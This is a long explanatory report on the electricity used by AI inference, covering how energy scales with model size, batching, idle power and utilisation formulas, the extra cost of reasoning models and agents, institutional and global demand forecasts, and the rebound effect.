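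This prediction rests partly on a choice the researchers made while fitting. By their own count, the number of operations needed to produce the next token is proportional to d² × L, as it is for reading. They arrived at d × L after trying various ways to simplify and group the terms. The simpler form describes 13 small models on one type of chip, and it might fail for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The researchers did not test models split across several chips, mixture-of-experts models or parameters stored in fewer than 16 bits, and they held the serving settings fixed.

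### Estimators that assume a straight line

Vartziotis and colleagues also offer a shortcut for estimating energy use when only the parameter count is known. They multiply that count by six operations and by 0.52 trillionths of a joule per operation, which gives 25 millijoules per written token for a model with 8 billion parameters and 218 for one with 70 billion. Like the training figures for the Noor models, these estimates are proportional to parameter count by construction, so they are not evidence of how energy use grows with model size.

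The shortcut uses six operations per parameter, which is the figure for training. Generating a token takes only two, so the shortcut counts three times too much arithmetic. It also leaves out static power and most of the memory traffic, which partly offsets the overcount. For 500 tokens in and 500 out, the estimate is within about 18 per cent of the measured energy for the 8-billion-parameter model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the measured energy was 2.7 times the estimate.

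Vartziotis and colleagues' fuller estimator adds memory traffic, with correction factors that grow with model size. Its estimates were within 5 to 27 per cent of the measurements by Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas, but this is a weak test because the same study was used to set the correction factors. Vartziotis and colleagues describe the growth in energy use as approximately linear, but their estimates rise 14-fold between 8 and 70 billion parameters, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.23. The correction factors reproduce the steep rise in the measurements but do not show why it occurs.

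The shortcut is also unsuitable for mixture-of-experts models, because it counts every parameter as active. For example, it estimates that GPT-OSS 120B, a mixture-of-experts model, uses 1.7 times as much energy per token as the dense Llama 3.3 70B.

Parameter count predicts energy use even less well for image and video generators. These generators usually start from random noise and refine it over many steps, running the whole model at each step. Chung and colleagues found that Hunyuan-DiT, an image generator with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy per picture than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has 8.1 billion. Hunyuan-DiT took 50 steps, compared with 28 for the larger model. Among video generators, a model with 5 billion parameters used more energy than one with 14 billion, mainly because it produced a sharper picture.

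### What choosing smaller models would save

A small model uses less energy than a large one even when energy grows more slowly than size. *Small is Sufficient* (da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much electricity the world would save if people used the smallest model that did a task nearly as well as the best. It puts the saving at 27.8 per cent of the electricity used by AI, or 31.9 TWh in 2025, which implies that AI used about 115 TWh that year. The saving would be about 7 per cent of the 485 TWh that the IEA gives for all data centres worldwide.

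The researchers selected the AI tasks whose models had more than 100 million downloads on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. For each task, they compared models on public tests and picked the best performer and an efficient model. They used download counts and visits to AI websites to estimate which models people use, then calculated how much energy would be saved if everyone switched to the efficient one.

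In text generation, for example, the efficient choice has 8 billion parameters and the best has 73 billion, and both score 0.6 on the chosen test, rounded to one decimal place. The researchers estimate that the larger model, at nine times the size, uses 4.4 times as much energy. In translation, the larger model has 15 times as many parameters, uses four times as much energy and scores 32.1 instead of 32.0. These figures imply that energy grows with model size raised to a power of about 0.7 for text generation and 0.5 for translation. If the researchers had scaled up the smaller model's energy in proportion to size, their estimate of the energy saved per answer by choosing the smaller model would have been about 2.4 times too large for text generation and 4.7 times too large for translation.

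The savings range from 1 per cent for some tasks to 98 per cent for others, depending on how mature the task is and which models people already use. In established fields such as image classification, large models perform only slightly better than small ones. Many developers already run small models because they lack the hardware for bigger ones, which limits how much more they can save. If everyone always used the best model, AI's electricity use would rise by 111 per cent, or about 127 TWh on the same base, which is far more than choosing efficient models would save.

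Downloads are a rough measure of use, because a developer may download a model once and send it a million requests, or download it repeatedly and hardly run it. The estimate also depends on users accepting slightly worse results, and a small gap on a public test can mean a large gap in quality on a demanding job.

The 31.9 TWh saving assumes that the number of requests stays the same. While chips are scarce, operators could use the freed capacity to serve other customers and consume about as much electricity as before.

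## How much does energy use depend on how a model is served?

The same model on the same chip can use several times more energy per token in one service than in another, depending mainly on how many requests the server handles at once and how long it sits idle. In Sánchez-Mompó and colleagues' tests of Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the number of requests per second predicted energy per request far better than model size did. The correlation was −0.95 for request rate and 0.32 for parameter count, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

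### Handling many requests together

Batching lets a chip process many requests together, so they share each fetch of the model's parameters from memory. The number of requests processed together is the batch size. Most services use continuous batching, in which the server adds new requests and removes finished ones after every token, so users don't have to wait for a whole batch to finish.

Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026), in *Understanding Efficiency*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on an H100. Each request used 0.12 watt-hours when requests were handled one at a time and 0.0096 watt-hours on a server with continuous batching. That is 12.5 times less, though some of the gain came from other improvements in the server software.

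They also report a 100-fold saving, to 0.0011 watt-hours per request, when requests arrived exactly half a second apart. That figure cannot include all the electricity the chip used, because it equals only about 4 joules. They say an idle H100 draws around 120 watts, which is 60 joules in half a second.

Increasing the batch size saves less energy when the batch is already a reasonable size. Niu and colleagues raised it from 32 to 1,024 and cut energy per token by a factor of two to three, with the steepest fall before the batch size reached 256. Chung and colleagues found three- to fivefold reductions across their tests. For one 32-billion-parameter model on a B200, increasing the number of simultaneous chats from 128 to 512 lowered energy per token from 0.209 to 0.151 joules.

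Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, explain the pattern by splitting a batch's energy in two:

**Energy of a batch = fixed energy + output tokens per request × energy per step**

The fixed part of the energy goes to reading the prompts and setting up. Each generation step writes one token for every request in the batch. Larger batches help as long as the requests can share most of the energy, but each request has its own prompt to read and its own key-value cache, so long prompts reduce the saving. On an H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, going from one request to 16 cut Llama 3.2 1B's energy per token by a factor of 6.3 with 512-token prompts and 1.17 with 4,096-token prompts, when answers were only 10 tokens long. With 512-token answers, the factors were 11.2 and 3.7.

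Batching can affect energy use per token more than a large difference in model size. Llama 3.2 1B used 2.2 to 2.4 joules per token when the H200 served one request at a time. Llama 3.1 8B, with eight times the parameters, used about 0.55 joules per token in batches of 16 with 128-token answers.

Batch size also determines whether some efficiency measures save energy. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) found that storing parameters as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers cut GPU energy by about a quarter on fully loaded machines. Chung and colleagues found a median saving of 11 per cent at batch sizes of 65 to 256. At batch sizes of 8 to 16, however, the 8-bit versions used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30 per cent, because the conversion adds work and the chip has too little to do to benefit from faster arithmetic. A forecaster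 who applied the saving from fully loaded machines to a lightly used service would wrongly predict a fall in energy use.

Operators can also adjust many other settings, such as how the work is divided between chips. *ECO* (2026) describes software that searches for a low-energy combination. Over 16 scenarios, the combinations it found cut measured GPU energy by an average of 40.5 per cent compared with the default and raised output speed by 20.7 per cent. The energy figure covers only the chips each set-up uses, so if a tuned set-up needs fewer chips, the idle power of the spare ones is not counted.

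### Response times and chip generations

Larger batches take longer at every step, so each user's answer appears more slowly. An operator that promises fast answers has to use batches smaller than the most efficient size, and that promise can affect energy use more than the age of the chip does.

Chung and colleagues compared the B200 with the older H100 under three limits on the typical gap between tokens: 50, 100 and 250 milliseconds. The B200 used less GPU energy per token in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35 per cent and a range from 82 per cent less energy to 53 per cent more. The H100 did best under the 50-millisecond limit. For one mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, two H100s could handle 128 requests at once within that limit, while one B200 could handle only 64, and the two H100s used less energy per token.

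The H200 GPU used 16 to 39 per cent less energy per token than the H100 for the dense models that Vellaisamy and colleagues tested. For the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, in batches of 16 with short prompts, it used 22 per cent more. Yang and Armour found that moving models between platforms, ranging from a desktop computer to servers, multiplied their GPU energy by 0.5 to 2.2 but barely changed the models' ranking. For the fully loaded machines they tested, a forecaster could therefore treat a change of hardware as a rough multiplier. Batch size is harder to treat this way because its effect depends on the model, the length of the text and the number of users.

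### From one request a second to sixteen

An operator cannot make a large batch unless enough requests arrive together. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) sent chat prompts to a model with 27 billion parameters at five different rates and recorded the power of the whole server. The server had two of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 chips, which belong to the same generation as the B200.

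| Requests per second | Server power (watts) | Tokens per second | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,185 | 401 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 1,265 | 595 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 1,327 | 1,158 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 1,354 | 1,449 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 1,375 | 1,494 | 0.92 |

Between the lowest and highest rates, the server's power rose by 16 per cent while energy per token fell by 69 per cent.

The last row is unrealistic for a working service because requests were almost certainly piling up in a queue. The server generated about 400 tokens a second at one request a second, so keeping up with 16 requests a second would have required several thousand, but it generated only 1,494. Most of the energy saving was already achieved at four requests a second.

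The same machine used about 29.8 joules per token when it worked through mathematics problems one at a time, 32 times as much as in the busiest chat test. The tasks differ, but most of the gap comes from the lack of batching.

Luo and colleagues also found that the GPUs accounted for only 55 to 59 per cent of the server's power. The CPUs drew about 340 watts at every request rate. Studies that meter only the GPUs, including those by Chung, by Vellaisamy, and by Yang and Armour, therefore omit much of the server's electricity use, though the missing share would be smaller in a server with more GPUs per CPU.

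### What a waiting chip draws

Operators keep models loaded on the machines they hold ready for busy hours, because loading a model on demand would make the next user wait. *The Model Parking Tax* (Vadari, 2026) measured how much power four kinds of Nvidia chip draw while waiting with a model loaded.

| Chip | Rated power (watts) | Idle, nothing loaded | Idle, program loaded | Loaded idle as share of rated |
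|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 300 | 54 | 80 | 27% |
| L40S | 350 | 36 | 103 | 29% |
| H100 | 700 | 72 | 122 | 17% |
| B200 | 1,000 | 182 | 234 | 23% |

The size of the model made almost no difference, as filling up to 72 gigabytes of memory changed the power by less than one watt. The extra draw comes from a default in Nvidia's software, which runs the chip's clock at full speed as soon as any program opens a session on it, even if the program then does nothing. A setting Nvidia added in late 2025 removes nearly all of the extra draw, with no measured delay to answers on the H100 and A100. Vadari estimates that using it everywhere would save about 460 gigawatt-hours a year, roughly 0.1 per cent of the electricity data centres used worldwide in 2025.

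Unloading the model would save the same extra power, but reloading it also takes energy. Vadari's break-even time is the energy used to load a model divided by the extra power needed to keep it ready. A model with 7 billion parameters took 30 seconds to load on an H100. If loading draws 100 to 300 watts and keeping the model ready takes an extra 50 watts, the break-even time is one to three minutes without a request.

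Most pauses are shorter than that. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the power of 756 GPUs at a university every second for 31 days. They counted every pause of at least five seconds in which a program was loaded but the chip did almost nothing. Half of the pauses lasted no more than nine seconds, and nine in ten lasted no more than 44. Chips running live services spent 61 per cent of their time and used 48 per cent of their energy in this state. Chips running training used 6 per cent of their energy in it.

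A university's services are probably less busy than a commercial chatbot, so Lei and colleagues also replayed request patterns from OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure cloud and the Chinese developer Qwen on their own chips. The share of energy used while chips waited for requests ranged from 7 per cent for Qwen's chat traffic to 65 per cent for Azure's coding requests. The replays ran one small model for 30 minutes on a fixed number of chips of one type. A company that switches machines to other work at night would waste less energy.

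### Berkeley Lab's formula

Forecasters have to turn all this into one number per server. Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab use a weighted average:

**Average power = working power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)**

Working power is what a server draws when busy. Working power and idle power are both fractions of the server's rated power. Berkeley Lab's 2024 report put utilisation at 40 per cent for inference servers, based on conversations with industry experts and very few measurements. Experts then told the researchers that the true figure was probably much lower, because operators keep spare capacity for busy hours.

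The June 2026 report therefore assumes that inference servers have the same utilisation as ordinary servers in companies' own data centres, which gives 20 per cent for 2030. Several experts supported the change, but no verifiable data confirm it.

Experts also dispute how much power idle servers draw. Servers measured at Brookhaven drew 20 per cent of their rated power when idle, but some experts suggested the share could reach 50 per cent because operators may change the power settings to shorten response times. A hardware architect at a large chip manufacturer supported the 20 per cent figure, but did not confirm whether it holds once customers install and manage the machines themselves.

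Vadari's measurements suggest that a server doing no work would probably draw less than 50 per cent of its rated power. Nvidia rates its server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, of which the chips account for 5.6. With programs loaded, eight idle chips would draw about 1 kilowatt. For the whole server to draw half its rated power while idle, the processors, fans and other parts would have to draw about 4.1 of their remaining 4.6 kilowatts.

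The experts may instead be describing lightly loaded servers. In Luo and colleagues' test at one request a second, the two GPUs drew 55 per cent of their rated power while the server produced tokens at about a quarter of its maximum rate.

### A worked example

Suppose a server draws 80 per cent of its rated power when working, close to the 82 per cent that Latif and colleagues recorded at full load, and 20 per cent when idle. At 20 per cent utilisation, its average power is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32 per cent of the rating, and idle time accounts for half of that. At 40 per cent utilisation, the average is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 44 per cent.

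The server now uses 37.5 per cent more electricity but does twice the work. Energy per unit of work is proportional to average power divided by utilisation, so it falls from 1.6 to 1.1, or by about 31 per cent. The table shows the same calculation under other assumptions, with working power kept at 80 per cent.

| Assumption | Idle power | Utilisation | Average power | Energy per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
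| Berkeley Lab's central case for 2030 | 20% | 20% | 32% | 100 |
| Utilisation from the 2024 report | 20% | 40% | 44% | 69 |
| Higher idle power only | 30% | 20% | 40% | 125 |
| Higher utilisation only | 20% | 30% | 38% | 79 |
| Berkeley Lab's High Inference Energy scenario | 30% | 30% | 45% | 94 |
| Experts' highest idle figure | 50% | 20% | 56% | 175 |

The High Inference Energy scenario, which raises idle power and inference utilisation to 30 per cent each, adds 20.6 per cent to projected American consumption in 2030. Higher idle power is waste, and on its own it would make each answer use a quarter more energy. Higher utilisation means that the servers do 50 per cent more work. Together, the two changes raise the average power of an inference server by 41 per cent in this example but reduce the energy used per unit of work by 6 per cent. Smith and colleagues report a rise in average power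 of about 28 per cent across all AI servers, including those used for training.

Cutting utilisation from 40 per cent to 20 has opposite effects on the two main kinds of forecast. In a stock model, where the number of servers is given, it lowers the electricity used by inference servers by 27 per cent. In a forecast that multiplies tasks by energy per task, it raises the total by 45 per cent, because the energy servers use while idle is spread over fewer answers. A forecaster who takes an efficiency figure from one kind of model and uses it in the other can therefore adjust the forecast in the wrong direction.

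### Where the formula breaks down

The formula treats a server as either working or idle, but a server handling a few requests is in between. Luo and colleagues' machine produced 27 per cent of its maximum output at one request a second. If its idle power were a quarter of its working power, as in the worked example, the formula would give an average of about 620 watts at 27 per cent utilisation, but the machine drew 1,185 watts.

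A GPU writing tokens for one or two users is busy nearly all the time, even though it could serve many more. The formula for estimating a server's power from its utilisation can still work if utilisation means the share of time the server is busy. But Smith and colleagues define utilisation as average computing load relative to the maximum, and with that definition the formula underestimates the power of servers that handle only a few requests at a time.

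Energy use also depends on how an operator spreads requests across GPUs. Lei and colleagues replayed Azure's coding requests on eight GPUs, first sharing them evenly and then sending them to only two or four of the chips while the rest ran at low speed with little to do. Concentrating the work cut GPU energy to 56 per cent of its previous level, although average utilisation across the eight chips hardly changed. But the 95th-percentile response time rose by 80 per cent with four chips working and by 93 per cent with two.

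At the powers in the worked example, a hypothetical site with 1,000 inference servers, each rated at 10 kilowatts and running at 20 per cent utilisation, would draw 3.2 megawatts. If demand doubled, the site would draw 4.4 megawatts and use less energy per answer. If demand stayed the same and the company moved all the work to 500 servers, those would draw 2.2 megawatts and the idle 500 would draw 1 megawatt, so the total would still be 3.2 megawatts. Consolidating the work would save energy only if the company switched the spare servers off or put them into a deeper idle state.

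### What commercial services have measured

Hardly any of these numbers come from a large commercial service. Yang and Armour kept their machines fully loaded and discarded the start and end of each run, while Luo and colleagues tested one server and one model. Lei and colleagues warn that their university's average utilisation does not represent industry. Vadari obtained readings from chips in production use, but only from 14 H100s over 18 days. Their average utilisation was 0.11 per cent, which is too low to assume for a company with a billion users.

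Google's breakdown of the energy used by a Gemini prompt fits poorly with 20 per cent utilisation. Idle machines account for about 10 per cent of the energy in the breakdown, but the formula gives half at that utilisation. With the power draws in the worked example, the idle share would fall to 10 per cent only if the servers were working about 70 per cent of the time. Google has not published its utilisation, and it may count a lightly loaded machine as working. It can also balance demand from many countries better than a smaller company could. Its figure therefore does not refute Berkeley Lab's average for the whole industry, but it suggests that utilisation differs widely between operators.

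## What happens to a forecast when users move to reasoning models and agents?

A request to a reasoning model or an agent can use ten to a thousand times as much energy as a short chat answer. If users switch to these systems, electricity use can rise even when the number of requests stays the same and the energy per token falls. A forecaster who multiplies the energy of a typical chat prompt by the number of prompts will miss most of that increase.

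### How one request becomes thousands of tokens

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and users usually see little of that text. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much energy the extra text uses, assuming a median of 300 tokens for a chat answer and 5,000 for a reasoning answer. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median energy per answer rises 13-fold, from 0.31 to 3.91 watt-hours. Even if engineers cut the energy per token to a third, a reasoning answer would still use about four times as much energy as a chat answer does now.

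An agent calls the model several times for each request. To repair a program, it might read some files, plan a change, make it, run the tests and read the results, with a new call at every step. The model retains nothing between calls, so each call has to include the conversation so far, with the files the agent has opened. Servers avoid some recomputation by keeping the key-value cache from earlier calls, but the chip still has to read the cached data from memory for each new token.

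*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. The engineer set 752 tasks, which took an average of five model calls each. Anthropic's service counted 993 million tokens, of which 94.8 per cent were cached text that the models read again and 0.4 per cent were text they wrote. Context built up because the engineer often gave the agent a new task in the same conversation. The average call read about 70,000 cached tokens in the first tenth of a session and 372,000 in the last.

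Batching saves less energy on agent workflows than it does on chat. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) reports GPU energy measurements for workflows of 2 to 30 agents running models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on an A100. Energy per written token fell steeply as the batch grew, but energy per prompt token stayed the same at every batch size. A busy server therefore saves less energy through batching as agents read more and write less, although re-reading cached text takes less energy than processing a new prompt.

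### The IEA's five bars

The IEA compares the GPU energy of one request in five cases, on a chart whose scale rises tenfold at each step.

| Case | Model | Watt-hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answer, medium model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, reasoning off | 0.05 | Measured |
| Text answer, large mixture-of-experts model | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.31 | Measured |
| Reasoning | The 70-billion-parameter model, reasoning on | 7.6 | Measured |
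| Agent | The same model, reasoning off | 1.14 | Derived |
| Agent with reasoning | The same model, reasoning on | 50 | Derived |

The measured figures come from the AI Energy Score, a public ranking of open models led by researchers at Hugging Face and the software company Salesforce. The IEA estimated the other two without running an agent. It assumed a task of four to six model calls and scaled up the 70-billion-parameter model's energy by the number of tokens. It calls the results indicative of the order of magnitude. The assumed number of calls is consistent with the engineer's average of five, but the engineer's calls contained far more text than a short test question.

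The thousandfold gap between the first bar and the last also depends on the choice of model. Fortune (2025) reported that, across the 40 models in the AI Energy Score tests, reasoning models used 30 times as much energy on average as models without reasoning or with it switched off. The gap was much wider for some models, including a slimmed-down version of DeepSeek's R1. The IEA's chart uses such a version, with a gap of about 150-fold. With the average gap, the reasoning bar would be 1.5 watt-hours. If an agent that reasons still used 6.6 times as much energy as reasoning alone, the last bar would be about 10 watt-hours instead of 50.

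Model size explains little of the variation in energy use among reasoning models. In the AI Energy Score rankings, Qwen3-0.6B used 0.55 watt-hours of GPU energy per query and SmolLM3-3B used 12.8, which is 23 times as much energy for five times the parameters. SmolLM3-3B also used more than the 70-billion-parameter model did with reasoning on. The gap between the two small models more likely comes from some small models writing very long answers than from a scaling exponent close to 2.

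The chart covers only GPUs. The data scientist Hannah Ritchie notes in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that GPUs can account for 50 to 60 per cent of a large data centre's energy, so a 50-watt-hour task might need as much as 100 watt-hours in total. Someone who set an agent 24 such tasks a day would use 2.4 kilowatt-hours, about 7 per cent of the average American's share of national electricity use, compared with about 0.03 kilowatt-hours for a hundred ordinary chat questions.

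### What an agent's task costs

Vartziotis and colleagues estimated the energy used over the engineer's ten weeks in two ways, and the results differed by a factor of 25. EcoLogits, an open estimator that bases GPU energy on only the tokens a model writes, gave about 10 kilowatt-hours. Their own estimator, which also counts the energy used to read cached text, gave about 250. That comes to 13 or 330 watt-hours per task, one below and one above the IEA's figure for an agent that reasons.

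Both totals are estimates, because outsiders cannot meter the machines that ran the engineer's requests. The higher one comes from an extended version of the estimator in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, whose correction factors are based on requests with 500 input and 500 output tokens. A typical call in the engineer's work read 153,000 cached tokens. If cached text used no energy, the estimate would drop from 250 kilowatt-hours to 37, so most of it comes from the part of the formula for cached text, which nobody has tested at this length.

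Energy per token is an awkward unit for such work. Dividing the two estimates by the 3.6 million tokens the models wrote gives about 10 and 250 joules per token, whereas Luo and colleagues' busy chat server used about 1. Energy use also depends on users' habits. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting every task in a new conversation would have cut the energy by about 60 per cent.

On smaller machines, researchers have metered whole tasks. Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Energy per Successful Goal*, ran 11,621 tasks with eight models, comparing a single model call with an agent that plans, uses tools and retries after a failure. They charged the energy of failed tasks to the successful ones:

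**Energy per successful task = energy per task attempted ÷ success rate**

The agent used more energy per successful task than a single call in 41 of 45 comparisons, and in the worst case 51 times as much. The other four comparisons all involved a calculation that a single call usually got wrong. The agent used a calculator, and at best it needed 4 per cent as much energy per correct answer as the single call. More generally, an agent that uses ten times as much energy per attempted task can use less per successful task only if a single call fails more than 90 per cent of the time.

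Retries raise energy per task without changing energy per call. In one logic problem, the agent failed twice and succeeded on its third attempt, using 487 joules over 21 model calls. The successful attempt alone used 159 joules, but the average per call was about 23 joules both for that attempt and for all three together. A forecaster who tracked only energy per call would not notice if agents began to retry more often.

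*Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for programming tasks. Measured energy use generally rose with the complexity of the agent set-up, but the more complex set-ups rarely did correspondingly better work. On a few tasks, a simple agent used slightly less energy than no agent at all. The review *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) calls the energy use of agents "largely unexplored". Forecasters therefore have no reliable multiplier for estimating the energy use of agent tasks from that of chat requests. These experiments suggest that no single multiplier would work, because the ratio depends on the type of task and on how often a simpler method succeeds.

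### A university in 2026 and 2030

Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, tested the usual shortcut on a whole institution. They modelled the electricity that AI companies would use to serve an Australian university with 20,000 students. The first stage of their model gives the energy of one request:

**Energy = server power × (input tokens × time per input token + output tokens × time per output token) × PUE × 1.31**

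The factor of 1.31 allows for uneven demand during the day, network equipment and spare machines. Commercial developers do not publish their model designs, so Garland and Heneghan used four stand-ins based on large open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. They assumed servers with eight H200 chips drawing 70 per cent of rated power, and randomly sampled prompt and answer lengths for six kinds of request.

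The median request used 0.297 watt-hours and the average request 0.797, because a few requests used far more than the rest. General chat averaged 0.26 watt-hours per request, reasoning 1.6, and the hardest problem-solving 5.5. The 10 per cent of requests that used the most energy accounted for 58 per cent of the total, and the top 1 per cent for 23 per cent. A hundred requests drawn from the whole mix would use about 80 watt-hours on average, compared with about 30 if each used the median amount.

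Garland and Heneghan compared their model's speeds with 13 published Nvidia test results that they had not used to fit it, and 12 were within a factor of two. Their median energy estimate is also close to the figures for a typical prompt from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. The match with Microsoft's figure of 0.31 watt-hours is weak support, because that figure comes from Oviedo and colleagues, whose study also supplied Garland and Heneghan's server power, PUE range and factor of 1.31. Agreement on the median also does not test the estimates for the requests that use the most energy, which determine the total.

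The second stage estimates how many requests the university generates. It multiplies the number of people by the share who use AI each week, the messages each user sends per week and the number of active weeks, then adds the calls that agents and other software make. The most likely number of weekly messages per user is 30 in the 2026 scenario, which is based on observed use, and 80 in the 2030 scenario. The last two rows below show what a planner would get by multiplying visible messages by the energy used by the median request.

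| | 2026, observed use | 2026, university-supported use | 2030, high integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages people send (million a year) | 17.2 | 32.1 | 64.6 |
| Model calls (million a year) | 19.4 | 44.2 | 140.2 |
| Modelled electricity (megawatt-hours) | 17.3 | 53.9 | 287.4 |
| Messages × 0.297 watt-hours (megawatt-hours) | 5.1 | 9.5 | 19.2 |
| Modelled electricity ÷ shortcut | 3.4 | 5.7 | 15 |

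The 15-fold shortfall in 2030 has two causes. Each message leads to 2.17 model calls, and the average call uses 6.9 times as much energy as the median request. Even with the correct number of calls, replacing the median with the average request's 0.797 watt-hours would capture only 39 per cent of the electricity, because agent calls carry more text than the requests behind that average. Agents' share of the total rises from about 8 per cent in the first scenario to 78 per cent in the last, while ordinary chat falls to 2 per cent.

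Much of this depends on assumptions about agents. Garland and Heneghan had no data on how often university users start one, and they assumed that retrieved documents and tool results add between 3,000 and 50,000 tokens to some agent calls. Their 5-to-95 per cent range for 2030 is 42 to 831 megawatt-hours, and they call that scenario a stress test. The 3.4-fold shortfall for 2026 depends much less on agents, because it comes mostly from the difference between the median and the average.

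The 2030 scenario also holds efficiency fixed at present levels. A uniform improvement would not change the ratio of 15 if the planner also updated the median. But a planner in 2026 would probably keep using today's median of 0.297 watt-hours, so the two errors would partly cancel. If energy per request fell eightfold by 2030, the university would use 36 megawatt-hours against a forecast of 19. If it fell 20-fold, the university would use 14, and the forecast would be too high. Energy per request would have to fall 17-fold to keep consumption at the observed 2026 level.

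### Ten billion questions a day

The IEA calculates the electricity needed for the world's chat use by assuming ten billion queries a day at 1 watt-hour each. These would use 10 gigawatt-hours a day, or 3.65 TWh a year, which is about 0.8 per cent of the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025. Ten billion is four times the number of prompts ChatGPT was reported to receive each day in mid-2025.

One watt-hour is three or four times what companies report for a typical prompt but only a little above Garland and Heneghan's average request. At the median of 0.297 watt-hours, the same ten billion queries would use 1.1 TWh a year. Applying their correction of 3.4 times gives 3.7 TWh, almost exactly the IEA's total. Applying their correction of 15 times gives 16 TWh, about 3 per cent of what data centres used in 2025. Text chat cannot explain the capacity that companies plan to build, even with a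 large allowance for hidden calls.

Ritchie finds that the IEA's sum covers only about 2 per cent of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Individual training runs account for little of the gap. The largest reported figure she cites is 0.31 TWh for xAI's Grok 4, though experiments and failed runs add to that. She thinks the most plausible explanation is AI built into other services, such as search summaries, social media feeds, advertising and translation.

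Agents could use the planned capacity with far fewer requests than chat. A billion agent tasks a day at 100 watt-hours each would use 36.5 TWh a year, which is ten times the IEA's total for chat, with a tenth as many requests. The same number of tasks would use 7.3 TWh at 20 watt-hours each, roughly the figure implied by the average difference in energy use with and without reasoning, once the rest of the data centre is included.

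In a June 2026 presentation, the IEA argued that the level of investment and projected electricity use "implies surging growth in new modes, like AI agents". Its reasoning is that chat is too small to need the planned data centres, so something else must be coming. But companies could also be building more than they will need. A planner who predicts growth in agents from the capacity plans can't then use that prediction as separate evidence that the capacity will be needed.

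### Can efficiency gains offset longer answers?

Oviedo and colleagues, who all work for Microsoft, are more optimistic. They estimate that a billion chat queries a day to large models would use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, including spare capacity and networking. If a tenth of those queries became long reasoning queries, the total would rise to 1.7 gigawatt-hours. Modest improvements that cut the energy per query by a factor of 1.5 to 3 would reduce it to 0.8.

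The researchers think larger savings are within reach, because developers already use the methods or are close to using them. They estimate possible gains of 1.5- to 10-fold from better models, 1.5- to 5-fold from better serving software and sending easy questions to small models, and 1.5- to 2.5-fold from hardware and cooling. Some of these gains overlap, so multiplying the extremes would overstate the total. They combine mid-range values and arrive at an 8- to 20-fold reduction.

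Google's energy use per median prompt fell 33-fold in one year, which suggests that gains of this size are possible, though part of the fall may reflect a change in which model handled the median prompt. Chung and colleagues' hardware tests support the lower end, since the B200 used a median of 35 per cent less energy than the H100, a 1.5-fold gain.

The offset depends heavily on the share of queries that become long. The published totals imply that a long query uses about 10.4 watt-hours on average, including overheads, compared with 0.73 for a short one. The table extends the calculation to larger shares, holding queries at a billion a day.

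| Share of long queries | Gigawatt-hours a day | Efficiency gain needed to return to 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.73 | None |
| 10% | 1.7 | 2.3-fold |
| 30% | 3.6 | 5-fold |
| 50% | 5.6 | 8-fold |
| 100% | 10.4 | 14-fold |

An 8- to 20-fold efficiency gain would thus offset a shift of half the queries to reasoning, and perhaps a shift of all of them. It would not be enough if the number of queries also rose sharply. If that number tripled and half the queries became long, a 23-fold gain would be needed.

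These estimates leave out most of what agents do. Oviedo and colleagues assume a 500-token prompt and count energy only for output tokens. They say that prompts of 100,000 tokens would use substantially more energy, and the typical call in the engineer's trace was longer than that. They expect caching to greatly reduce the extra energy, but Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that reading the cache uses most of an agent's energy. Until someone measures the energy a commercial service uses in long conversations, the optimistic case is much better supported for long answers than for agents.

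### The rebound effect

Efficiency gains can also cause some of the growth they are expected to offset. The rebound effect is the extra use that results when a service becomes cheaper or more efficient. If energy per task halves and people run 50 per cent more tasks as a result, total energy falls by a quarter instead of a half. If they run more than twice as many, total energy rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

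Recent totals look like a strong rebound. The IEA reports that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025. If both figures applied to the same work, that work would have grown at least 15-fold. Major AI providers reported that active users tripled over the year and revenue grew fivefold. Panigrahy and colleagues cite Uber, which used 5.5 times as many tokens as a year earlier and paid half as much for each. Its spending on tokens would therefore have risen about 2.75-fold, and the company used up its annual AI budget within months.

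None of this shows how much of the growth cheaper AI caused. Models improved over the same period, and Uber's staff may have used more tokens because agents had become useful, whatever the price. The cause matters to a forecaster because growth driven by low prices should slow when efficiency gains slow, while growth driven by better abilities could continue after the gains run out, and electricity use would then rise faster.

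Data centres' electricity use barely rose between 2010 and 2018, even though people used much more computing, because each computation needed far less energy than before. This is the best evidence against assuming that a rebound in use always cancels efficiency gains.

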